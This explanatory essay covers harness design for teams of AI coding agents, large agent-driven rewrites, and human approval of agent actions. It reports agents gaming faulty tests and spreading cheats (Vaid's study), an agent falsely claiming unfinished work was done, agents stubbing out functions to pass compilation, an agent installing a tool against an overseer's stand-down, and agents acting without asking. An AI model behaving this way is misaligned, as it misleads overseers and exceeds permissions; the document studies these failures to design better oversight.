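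Many services don't accept such keys, but the replacement agent can search for a pull request that mentions task 311 before opening one. If it can't tell whether the first attempt succeeded, the harness should mark the outcome as unknown and stop until a person or program has checked. Jarmak tested this by killing a worker just after it had requested an outside change. A simple recovery procedure sent the request again and reported success, while the guarded procedure stopped without resending it.

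### Two agents with the same task

A harness usually lends a task to an agent for a limited time and renews the loan while the agent shows signs of life. If the signs stop, it gives the task to someone else. But the first agent may only have lost its connection, and then two agents hold the same task. An ownership number lets the system reject the outdated one:

| Time | Event | Current number |
|---|---|---|
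| 9:00 | The harness gives task 311 to agent A with ownership number 1 | 1 |
| 9:20 | Agent A loses its network connection but keeps working | 1 |
| 9:30 | The loan expires, and the harness gives the task to agent B with number 2 | 2 |
| 9:40 | Agent A reconnects and submits its change with number 1, which the system rejects | 2 |
| 9:55 | Agent B submits its change with number 2, and the system sends it on for testing | 2 |

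The expired loan alone wouldn't have stopped agent A, because nobody told it that it had lost the task. The comparison has to happen where the change arrives, and agents must have no other route into the repository. Agent B's number only qualifies its change for testing, since the current owner can still write bad code. Jarmak takes the method from Chubby, a lock service that Google described in 2006.

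Agents still need the key as well as the number. If agent A had opened its pull request at 9:15, before it lost its connection, agent B would need the key to avoid opening a second one.

A developer working with one agent in a terminal needs none of this. Jarmak suggests asking whether a crash would lose valuable work, whether the task waits for outside events, and whether it has irreversible effects. If all three answers are no, a timer and a simple lock are usually enough. One of Jarmak's own maintenance jobs does about 44 seconds of work every two hours, and its protection against overlapping runs never triggered in 77 runs.

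### Planners, workers and separate copies

Agents that share a folder can break one another's tests with half-finished edits, so each needs its own working copy. Carlini gave each agent its own container and copy of the repository. Cursor goes further and gives each of its cloud agents a virtual machine. More than 30% of the pull requests Cursor merges internally come from these agents, according to Anthropic (2026).

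Agents working in separate copies still need a way to divide the work. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, January 2026) describes Cursor's first attempt, in which equal agents claimed tasks in a shared file that only one agent at a time could lock and edit. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them produced as much as two or three. Removing the lock made the system more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts.

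Cursor then separated planning from coding. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026), explains the arrangement it settled on:

1. A root planner owns the whole goal, divides it into tasks and writes no code.
2. If part of the goal is large enough, the planner hands it to a sub-planner, which can divide it again.
3. A worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the repository and doesn't communicate with other workers.
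4. The worker sends the planner a report of what it did, including any concerns and departures from the plan.

An intermediate design made one agent responsible for planning, delegation, review and merging. The agent paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and claimed to have finished before the work was done.

In the final arrangement, several hundred agents worked on a web browser for a week, making up to about 1,000 commits an hour. Cursor had first required every commit to be free of errors, but then a single typo could halt the system while many agents tried to fix it. It decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and suggests repairing a snapshot before release. Those errors were acceptable in an experimental browser that nobody depended on. For the shop, agents could merge into a shared development version, and only snapshots that pass every check would go live.

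### Merge conflicts

Agents that edit separate working copies must eventually merge their changes, and a merge conflict occurs when two changes affect the same lines. Any two agents can conflict, so 16 agents form 120 possible pairs and 300 agents form 44,850. Carlini found that conflicts were frequent among 16 agents but that Claude could resolve them. Cursor, using far more agents, found that workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.

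Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), compares Cursor's old harness with a redesigned one. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual. Agents had no internet access and didn't know about the test suite that Cursor used for grading. The runs with xAI's Grok 4.5 differed most:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Under 2 hours, then paused | 4 hours |
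| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the code | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

In the new harness, planners make the design decisions themselves and must not let two branches of the work decide the same question. They record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a reference that the compiler checks. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts. When a worker flags a file that has grown too large, the system blocks changes to it while another agent splits it up.

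After four hours, the new harness had passed 73% to 85% of the tests with four combinations of models, while the old one had passed 11% to 77%. All four new runs later reached 100%. Cursor changed many things at once and reports one run per combination, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most.

Using a strong model only for planning saved a lot of money. A run with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker cost $10,565. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, the run cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Lower planning costs don't guarantee a cheaper run, however. Claude Fable 5 cost slightly less than Opus as a planner, but its workers used several times as many tokens, and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives that run's total as $2,234.

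### When one agent does better

Extra agents help only if the work can be divided. Carlini's team of sixteen agents made good progress while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one giant test. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this with a new test script that compiled most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault involved the files compiled by the agents' compiler, and the script could narrow those down further. Each agent could then work on different bugs in different files.

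Some tasks are hard to split among agents. In the program for the Big Bang's afterglow, a small mistake in one stage changes the results of every later stage, so finding it means following the whole chain. Anthropic judged that this work better suited one agent working in sequence, with helpers for occasional subtasks.

There is little direct evidence on whether a team beats a single agent at the same cost. Cursor compared two team designs with each other, and Anthropic's three-agent harness cost over 20 times as much as its single agent. Lin suspects that teams help mainly because each agent has less to keep in context, rather than because they work in parallel. If that is right, a planner and one worker might provide much of the benefit. A sensible default is to start with one agent and add others when the task has parts that can be checked separately.

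### Cheating that spreads

When agents can see one another's work, they can copy bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. The problems came from ImpossibleBench, so each had a test with a wrong expected value. The instructions banned writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

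In the team experiments, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, which only a cheat could do. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, with these results:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
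| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat judged by a reviewing model, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments with somewhat different set-ups, but the effect of an accepted cheat is far too large for those differences to explain. With GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat also raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

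In the first round, when the record was still empty and offered no example of cheating, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three more rounds, the share of cheaters had risen from 11% to 30% where the planted honest agents stayed silent, but was only 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

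Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% without the earlier cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, and it also gives them a method that passes. The label clearly matters, since agents copied identical code much more often when the record marked it as accepted. But many agents copied rejected cheats too, so permission can't be the whole explanation.

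Models also differ in how often they cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. That may not hold for other Claude models or other settings. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's tasks were also unusual because honest work could never pass, and in most of the experiments the first cheat was planted.

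### What agents should see of one another's work

Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Rejecting a cheat but leaving it in the shared record offers limited protection, so it seems safer to keep rejected code where other agents can't read it. Vaid hasn't tested whether removing rejected code from the record stops cheats from spreading.

This conflicts slightly with the advice to keep a list of failed approaches. A team can follow both by recording why an approach failed but leaving out its code. For example, the note "The test for refunds expects the wrong total; reported, don't work around it" helps the next agent without giving it code to copy.

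Agents still need some shared information. Cursor's old harness ended up with three SQL packages because planners didn't know about one another's decisions. Design decisions and merged code should be visible to every agent that depends on them, but a worker rarely needs to read another worker's unreviewed submission. If a cheat gets into the merged code, the team should remove it rather than just mark it as a mistake, because agents share that code.

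Warnings need to arrive early and through a channel that agents notice. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18, but in another, a note in the record had almost no effect. Even with a chat warning, 82% of agents cheated once the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A harness could send an agent's report of a faulty test straight to a planner or a person and hold back the affected tasks until someone has corrected the test.

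## Which software engineering practices carry over to agents?

Programmers developed version control, code review and modular design to cope with their own mistakes. Some of these practices work just as well when an agent writes the code. Others relied on people remembering decisions, caring about their reputation or working slowly enough to notice a problem. One team at OpenAI learned a lot about which practices carry over by banning handwritten code.

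### OpenAI's experiment

In late August 2025, the team started with an empty repository. Codex, running GPT-5, used a few existing templates to generate the first files, including AGENTS.md. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. Three engineers had directed the agents to produce roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Lopopolo reports that this was 3.5 per engineer per day and that the rate rose as the team grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.

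Lopopolo blames the slow early progress on the environment, which lacked the tools and structure agents needed to work towards larger goals. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex add it to the repository.

Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Nobody built the product by hand for comparison, and OpenAI sells Codex, so the estimate is weak evidence. The account is more useful for describing how the team kept a million lines of code consistent.

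Each business area of the product, such as its settings, has six layers in a fixed order: types, configuration, data access, services, runtime and user interface. Dependencies can run in only one direction through these layers. Functions that every area needs, such as login and monitoring, enter through a single interface. Linters and structural tests, which Codex also wrote, reject any other connection.

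If the shop from the earlier sections adopted these layers, its refunds page would belong to the user interface and the rule that caps refunds to the services. The page could use the rule, but the rule couldn't use anything from the page, so a change to the page's code couldn't break it. A structural test can enforce this in three steps:

1. It reads the import statements in every file, which list the other files that the code uses.
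2. It works out the layer of each file from its folder.
3. It fails if any import runs the wrong way.

Six layers have 6 × 5 = 30 possible dependencies of one layer on another. Allowing dependencies in only one direction along a fixed order rules out at least half of them and makes circular dependencies between layers impossible.

Lopopolo says companies usually postpone such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but this team needed it early. Agents copy the patterns they find in a repository, including bad ones, so a careless shortcut can spread quickly.

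Other linters check the format of log messages, the naming of data types and the size of files. The rules specify the result but not the method. For example, code must check the structure of data where it enters the program, but the team didn't specify which library to use. When a written guideline doesn't work well enough, the team turns it into an automatic check.

The team also keeps plans in the repository. Small changes get a brief, temporary plan, while complex work gets a file with a log of progress and decisions. The team stores active plans, finished plans and a list of known flaws together, along with a document that grades each business area and layer. An agent that can read finished plans may follow an outdated one, a risk described earlier.

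### Merging quickly and cleaning up later

Few checks can block a pull request in this repository. Agents do almost all the reviewing, and human review is optional. If a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it instead of holding up the work. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce changes much faster than people can attend to them, waiting slows the team more than correcting mistakes does. Lopopolo adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team with low output.

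The trade-off depends on three quantities. Let *q* be the probability that a change has a fault that waiting would have caught, *c* the extra time and money lost by fixing it after the merge, and *w* the time and money lost by waiting. Merging first loses less on average when *qc* < *w*. If 5% of page-layout changes have such a fault and each fault takes an extra 20 minutes to fix, *qc* is one minute, which is less than almost any wait for a reviewer. For the shop's refund code, *c* includes money already paid to customers, which faster agents don't recover. *c* also grows if other agents build on the faulty code before anyone notices.

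OpenAI's product was an internal beta, so its faults were probably easy to fix. A team that applies the same merge policy to a payment system will have the same low *w* but a higher *c*.

Rerunning failed tests can also hide real faults. Suppose a timing bug makes a test fail in 30% of runs. If the team runs the test once, they miss the bug 70% of the time. If they accept any pass within three runs, they miss it 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, of the time.

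A team can merge quickly and still check every change thoroughly. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) describes a Microsoft team that also started from an empty repository, in January 2026. On October 21, its nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests, about 135 each. Automated checks and reviewing agents examined every pull request, while the engineers concentrated on riskier changes and on cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed. An automatic check adds little to *w*, so there is less reason to skip it than to skip a human review. However, the number of pull requests doesn't show how much useful work the team did that day.

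The OpenAI team's speed created cleanup work. The team used to spend every Friday removing what it called "AI slop", but this couldn't keep up with the agents. It then wrote down a set of "golden principles", such as using shared packages instead of writing new helper functions and never guessing the structure of incoming data. Background agents regularly scan the code for departures from these principles, update the quality grades and open small pull requests with repairs. A person can review most of these pull requests in under a minute.

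Lopopolo's account shows that cleaning up code now takes less of the engineers' time, but not how well the cleanup works, because it gives no measurements of code quality before and after the change. Reviewers can't learn much about a repair in one minute, so the team depends on its tests to detect whether the repair alters what the program does.

The team doesn't yet know whether the architecture of a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years. It is also still learning where human judgment helps most and how to record that judgment so agents can keep using it. Better models may change the answers.

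### Practices that catch anyone's mistakes

Several software engineering practices carry over to agents with little alteration because they don't depend on the experience or good intentions of whoever writes the code. Version control lets a team undo a bad change whether a person or an agent made it. Module boundaries limit how far a fault can spread, and typed interfaces let a compiler reject parts that don't fit together. Continuous integration runs the same checks on every change, and keeping changes small leaves less code to search when a check fails.

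Running many agents at once can still cause trouble. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using up to 64 agents to translate a program into another programming language. Two minutes into the main stage, one agent ran a version control command that sets aside all uncommitted changes, another restored them, and then an agent ran a command that discards them. A separate working copy for each agent would have prevented this, but Sumner didn't have enough disk space. The agents therefore shared four copies, with instructions to use only version control commands that commit a specific file.

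Code review also carries over. People who write code want it accepted, which makes them poor judges of it, and Sumner found that Claude behaved the same way. Two other agents therefore reviewed each change. They saw only the change itself, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, a reviewer noticed that new code, which had compiled without errors, freed a piece of memory while another library was still using it.

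### What people contribute without being asked

Developers bring experience and unwritten habits to a codebase. Böckeler calls these an implicit harness in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*. Developers absorb their team's conventions, find complicated code tiring to work with and know that their name is on the commit. They also work in small steps, which gives them time to think. An agent has no organizational memory or social accountability, and it can't distinguish an important convention from a mere habit.

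A practice that relies on these qualities needs a substitute:

| What a developer brings | Possible substitute for agents |
|---|---|
| Dislike of a 300-line function | A linter that limits the length of functions or files |
| Memory of a decision made in a chat | A record of the decision in the repository |
| A reputation that colleagues can rely on | The same checks on every change, however good the agent's earlier work was |
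| Time to notice a bad pattern before it spreads | Regular scans and small repairs |
| Knowledge of which flaws the business tolerates | A list of known flaws, with reasons for leaving them |

The substitutes are only partial. A length limit catches a 300-line function, but an agent can satisfy it by splitting the function into six confusing pieces. Böckeler accepts that experience can only partly be made explicit, and argues that a good harness should direct human attention to where it matters most, not try to remove it.

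Sumner's project began with a similar problem. Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, which requires them to release memory by hand, and they often released it twice, too early or never. A strict style guide could have reduced these mistakes, but reviewers would have had to remember and enforce it. In Rust, the compiler rejects many such mistakes, and cleanup code runs automatically. Sumner prefers a compiler error to a style guide because the feedback comes sooner. This was a good reason to change languages even before agents, but it had been too much work to be practical.

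### When writing code becomes cheap

Some advice was sound because programmers' time was expensive. In a well-known essay from 2000, Joel Spolsky called rewriting a program from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that agents have changed this calculation. Shopify, for example, is replacing the shared code for its mobile apps with separate Swift and Kotlin versions. A core team of six engineers rebuilt its Shop app in 12 weeks.

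Duplicated code can cause problems even when it takes little effort to write. Two copies of a rule have to agree, and someone has to find both whenever the rule changes. This is why the OpenAI team tells agents to use shared packages within its repository. The shop could safely let two reports have their own layout code, but it should define the cap on refunds in one place.

Agents also change the choice between using an outside library and writing the code. OpenAI's team needed a small function to limit how many tasks run at once. It had an agent write one instead of installing a library, so that the function would fit the team's monitoring tools and behave exactly as the product required. Agents can also read and change the function. For larger components, the team prefers "boring" technology, which changes little and appears often in models' training data.

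A team that replaces a library gives up the bug reports and fixes from the library's other users. That hardly matters for a small helper function, but it would be a serious loss for encryption code, where a subtle fault can go unnoticed for years.

### New code and old code

OpenAI and Microsoft's Cowork team both began with empty repositories, so they could choose languages and boundaries that suit automatic checks. Böckeler points out that teams with old code often can't do this. Tangled codebases most need a harness, but they are also the hardest to build one for, because they may lack the types a type checker relies on and the clear modules needed to enforce boundaries.

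Bun's port to Rust shows the difficulty on a small scale. The Zig code compiled as a single unit, which allowed circular dependencies to form between its parts. Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 packages, and Rust doesn't allow them between packages. Agents had to classify and move the tangled code before the compiler revealed about 16,000 errors. OpenAI's layers would have prevented most of these circular dependencies.

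Old code has an advantage, however, because it can supply the right result for a translation, whereas someone has to decide what the right result is for a new feature. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used agents to translate part of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust and required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The work covered about 25,000 lines, took two weeks and introduced no known regressions (new faults in things that used to work).

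A team can sometimes create such a check where none exists. Before an agent replaces the shop's refund code, the team could run the old code on last year's refunds and save the results. The new code would have to match them, and a person would examine every difference. This makes the old behavior the standard even where it is wrong. If the old code allowed two refunds that together exceeded the payment, the new code would have to allow them too in order to match the saved results.

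### Two rewrites with behavior to test against

The best-documented large rewrites so far are those of Bun and GitHub's Copilot runtime, the program that runs sessions, tools and model calls for GitHub's agents. Both moved to Rust in 2026, but their teams organized the work very differently.

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Old language | Zig | TypeScript |
| New code | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
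| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of model use | About $165,000 before the merge | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |
| Merging | All at once | 128 pull requests |

Sumner wanted the Rust code to resemble the Zig code as closely as possible, and left improvements for later. The work had six main stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned this into a guide, and agents prepared a list of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
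2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. They translated all 1,448 files, with two reviewing agents for each author. None of the result worked yet.
4. They divided up the compiler errors and fixed them package by package.
5. They got the program to start and its basic commands to run.
6. They fixed failing tests until the full suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

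The tests made this possible. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same suite could test either version. On Linux it made almost 1.4 million separate comparisons. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. Agents told to make the packages compile replaced functions with empty stand-ins, so Sumner began instructing the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

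Even that suite missed some regressions. Sumner knew of 19 by July 2026, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version users receive, so the file was never added there, although developers' own test versions worked normally. In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the old code usually had 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that. The lower limit also exposed an error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

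Sumner counts 128 old bugs that the new version fixes. The two numbers can't be compared fairly, because people had spent years finding faults in the old version and only weeks using the new one. But the new version does work in production. Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June, and Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program. The project had unusual resources, because Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an unreleased Anthropic model. He also wrote the first version of Bun and supervised the agents himself.

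GitHub's team translated the Copilot runtime to Rust one component at a time in the main version of the code and shipped 135 releases along the way. An interface connected the Rust code to the old Node.js program during the move, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). If a component caused trouble, the team could look for the cause in one recent change.

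These changes were smaller than Bun's, but the 128 pull requests still averaged over 6,000 lines each, for a total of more than 800,000. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no human read all of the new code. Jovanović also says that teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages, contrary to the popular story that one engineer did everything.

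Sumner rejected a gradual move because it requires temporary code to join the old and new parts. GitHub accepted the temporary code and never had to switch everything at once. Neither team tried both methods, so the cases don't show which is better. They do suggest that strong tests can partly replace small changes as protection against errors. A team without a test suite like Bun's should move gradually, as GitHub did, because it will need to find faults by looking at what changed.

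Neither project shows that agents can rewrite any old system. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss things the old program does that no document or test records. Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it dangerously naive to expect a few engineers with AI to modernize millions of lines in months. Jarmak describes large organizations where one system can span many repositories and languages, and where the tests may be incomplete or too slow to run in full on each change. Jarmak treats the transfer of results between small and large codebases as an assumption to test.

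### Is agent-written code harder to build on?

A successful rewrite shows that the code works now. Maintainability is how easily someone can change it later, and the best controlled evidence comes from Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They took tasks from four benchmarks of real repositories and turned each into two steps:

1. The researchers removed the bodies of the functions involved, and an agent rewrote them. Its version had to pass all the tests for existing behavior, and it couldn't already solve the benchmark's task.
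2. An agent using the same model then attempted the benchmark's task twice, once on the agent's version of the code and once on the original human version.

Four models took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. On the 406 tasks that all four could attempt, the average success rates were:

| Type of task | Tasks | On human code | On agent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 210 | 56.5% | 52.5% |
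| New feature | 104 | 43.5% | 37.3% |
| Refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) | 70 | 53.9% | 45.7% |
| New feature and refactoring | 22 | 28.4% | 21.6% |

Agents did worse on agent code than on human code by an average of about 5.5 percentage points. They did worse in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and the largest loss was 13.1 points. Each agent attempted each task only once in each condition, so the results for individual combinations are unreliable, but the evidence for the overall pattern is stronger. In a wider set that included tasks only some models could attempt, the two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases, and the agent succeeded only on the human code in 64% of them. If authorship made no difference, the split should have been close to even.

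Patel and colleagues then looked for the cause. They found that differences in how the first step's code handled errors or invalid input predicted which version would fail. For example, where a human's function reported an error if a value was missing, an agent's might continue with an empty value. When the agent's code differed in this way, the odds that the later task would succeed only on the human version were 1.83 times as high. Still, the researchers could trace only about a fifth of the failures on agent code directly to these differences. Standard measures of code complexity, such as the number of possible paths through a function, didn't predict which version would fail.

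The comparison may be somewhat unfair to agents. People wrote the later tasks and their tests for the human version of the code, so a test might expect the exact error that version reports. The human code had also been reviewed in a real project, while the agent's came straight from one attempt. Newer models may do better, and the study didn't test how easily people can build on agents' code.

Other research suggests the same but is harder to interpret. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites a comparison in which AI-generated code had 63% more "code smells" (signs of poor design, such as overlong functions). It also cites a study in which AI tools sped up development only temporarily, because warnings and complexity accumulated and slowed later work. However, Patel and colleagues' complexity measures failed to predict which code would cause trouble, which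 is a reason not to rely on signs of poor design alone.

This also affects which automatic rules are worth enforcing. A limit on file size keeps code tidy, but OpenAI's rule about checking data where it enters the program addresses the kind of difference that Patel and colleagues found. A team can go further by specifying and testing how each important function handles missing or invalid input. In the shop, a refund request without an amount should return an error. If an agent's code treats the missing amount as zero, every test with a valid amount will still pass, and the next agent may build on the mistake.

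## When should a person approve what an agent does?

Tests and access limits work without anyone present, but they can't settle every decision. For example, an agent that has copied data to a new database table may not know whether it can delete the old one. Harnesses often leave such decisions to a person through a permission prompt, a request to approve one action before the agent takes it. People approve almost all of these prompts, and in one large experiment they approved most of the dangerous actions too. Their attention seems more useful for reviewing plans and the few actions that nobody can undo.

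### Four ways to involve a person

Suppose the shop asks an agent to move its refund records to a new table. A person could supervise the work in four ways:

| Method | What happens in this task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | The harness asks before each command, such as `python migrate.py` | There are many prompts, and the command doesn't show what the script will do |
| Approve a plan | The agent proposes to create the new table, copy the records and delete the old table, then waits | The agent may run into something the plan doesn't cover |
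| Intervene during the run | The person watches and stops the agent when it starts to delete the old table | The person has to notice in time |
| Answer the agent's questions | The agent asks whether anything still uses the old table | The agent has to realize that it should ask |

Claude Code has a plan mode for the second method. The agent can read files and run commands to explore, but it normally can't edit code until the user approves its plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can approve the plan and let a model review the later actions, approve it but check each edit themselves, or send the agent back to planning. They can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. Approval ends plan mode, so the option the user picks also determines who checks the agent's later actions.

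Many people combine these methods. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 69.2% interrupt or redirect agents during a run and 52.3% check the result at the end.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and half of all turns lasted under about 45 seconds.

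Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. New users also had less reason to interrupt, because Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for most actions.

Most interruptions don't seem to be about safety. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching an agent is a good way to steer it, but does little to prevent a fast mistake like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

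Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval before acting in only 11%. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping, and the study can't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

### Whether an agent knows when to ask

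An agent may need a fact from the user, such as which of two files they mean, or permission, such as to delete a file permanently. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models recognize both situations. Ten models first judged proposed actions in short scenarios involving files, messages, purchases and code. They then carried out 48 of those scenarios as tasks, using simulated tools.

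Every model asked the user less often when acting than when judging. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. An agent that can explain when it should ask may therefore still act without asking.

Explicit rules worked much better. When a written policy determined the right decision, the three models tested this way scored between 97.3% and 100%. A team should therefore list the actions that need approval and have the harness enforce the list where it can, instead of telling an agent to use its judgment.

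The person's answer also has to be clear. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a researcher who replied to an agent's suggestions with "continué", which the researcher habitually used to mean "keep talking". The agent took it as approval and began installing a tool, although a second agent responsible for oversight had told it to stand down. A prompt that names the action and offers a yes and a no avoids this confusion.

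### Why people approve nearly everything

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic sees the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove this. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they spotted a danger. But the gap suggests that people engage more with plans.

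Other evidence of fatigue is more direct. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, only 47.7% of respondents said they read prompts carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of its 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules were as broad as the earlier example, which allows every Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

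Many approval prompts also give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that prompts for single commands, the most common kind in products, carry the least information. Prompts for file edits often include a preview of the change.

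### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran its auto mode classifier, the model that can replace most permission prompts, on the same commands.

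The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The published totals also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change as the session went on. Adding a tired person behind the classifier would have helped little, since the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through.

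The difference is too large to dismiss, but the experiment has important limits. Anthropic commissioned it and sells the product that did better. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose and knew less about what a command might affect. The results also omit how many harmless commands each side blocked, which matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

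Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the sessions, all of them came from a set Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent confirmation. Willison notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and doubts that any classifier could stop an attack in which a package's ordinary-looking setup instructions install a second, malicious package.

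### An independent comparison

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three approval designs on people without a software background. Each of the 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

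| Design | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and passes the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model in the second design passed all seven unrequested actions to the person, so it reduced the number of prompts without making those decisions. Advance rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their gap with approving every action was statistically reliable, but their gap with the second design was not. Having fewer prompts didn't by itself make people stricter.

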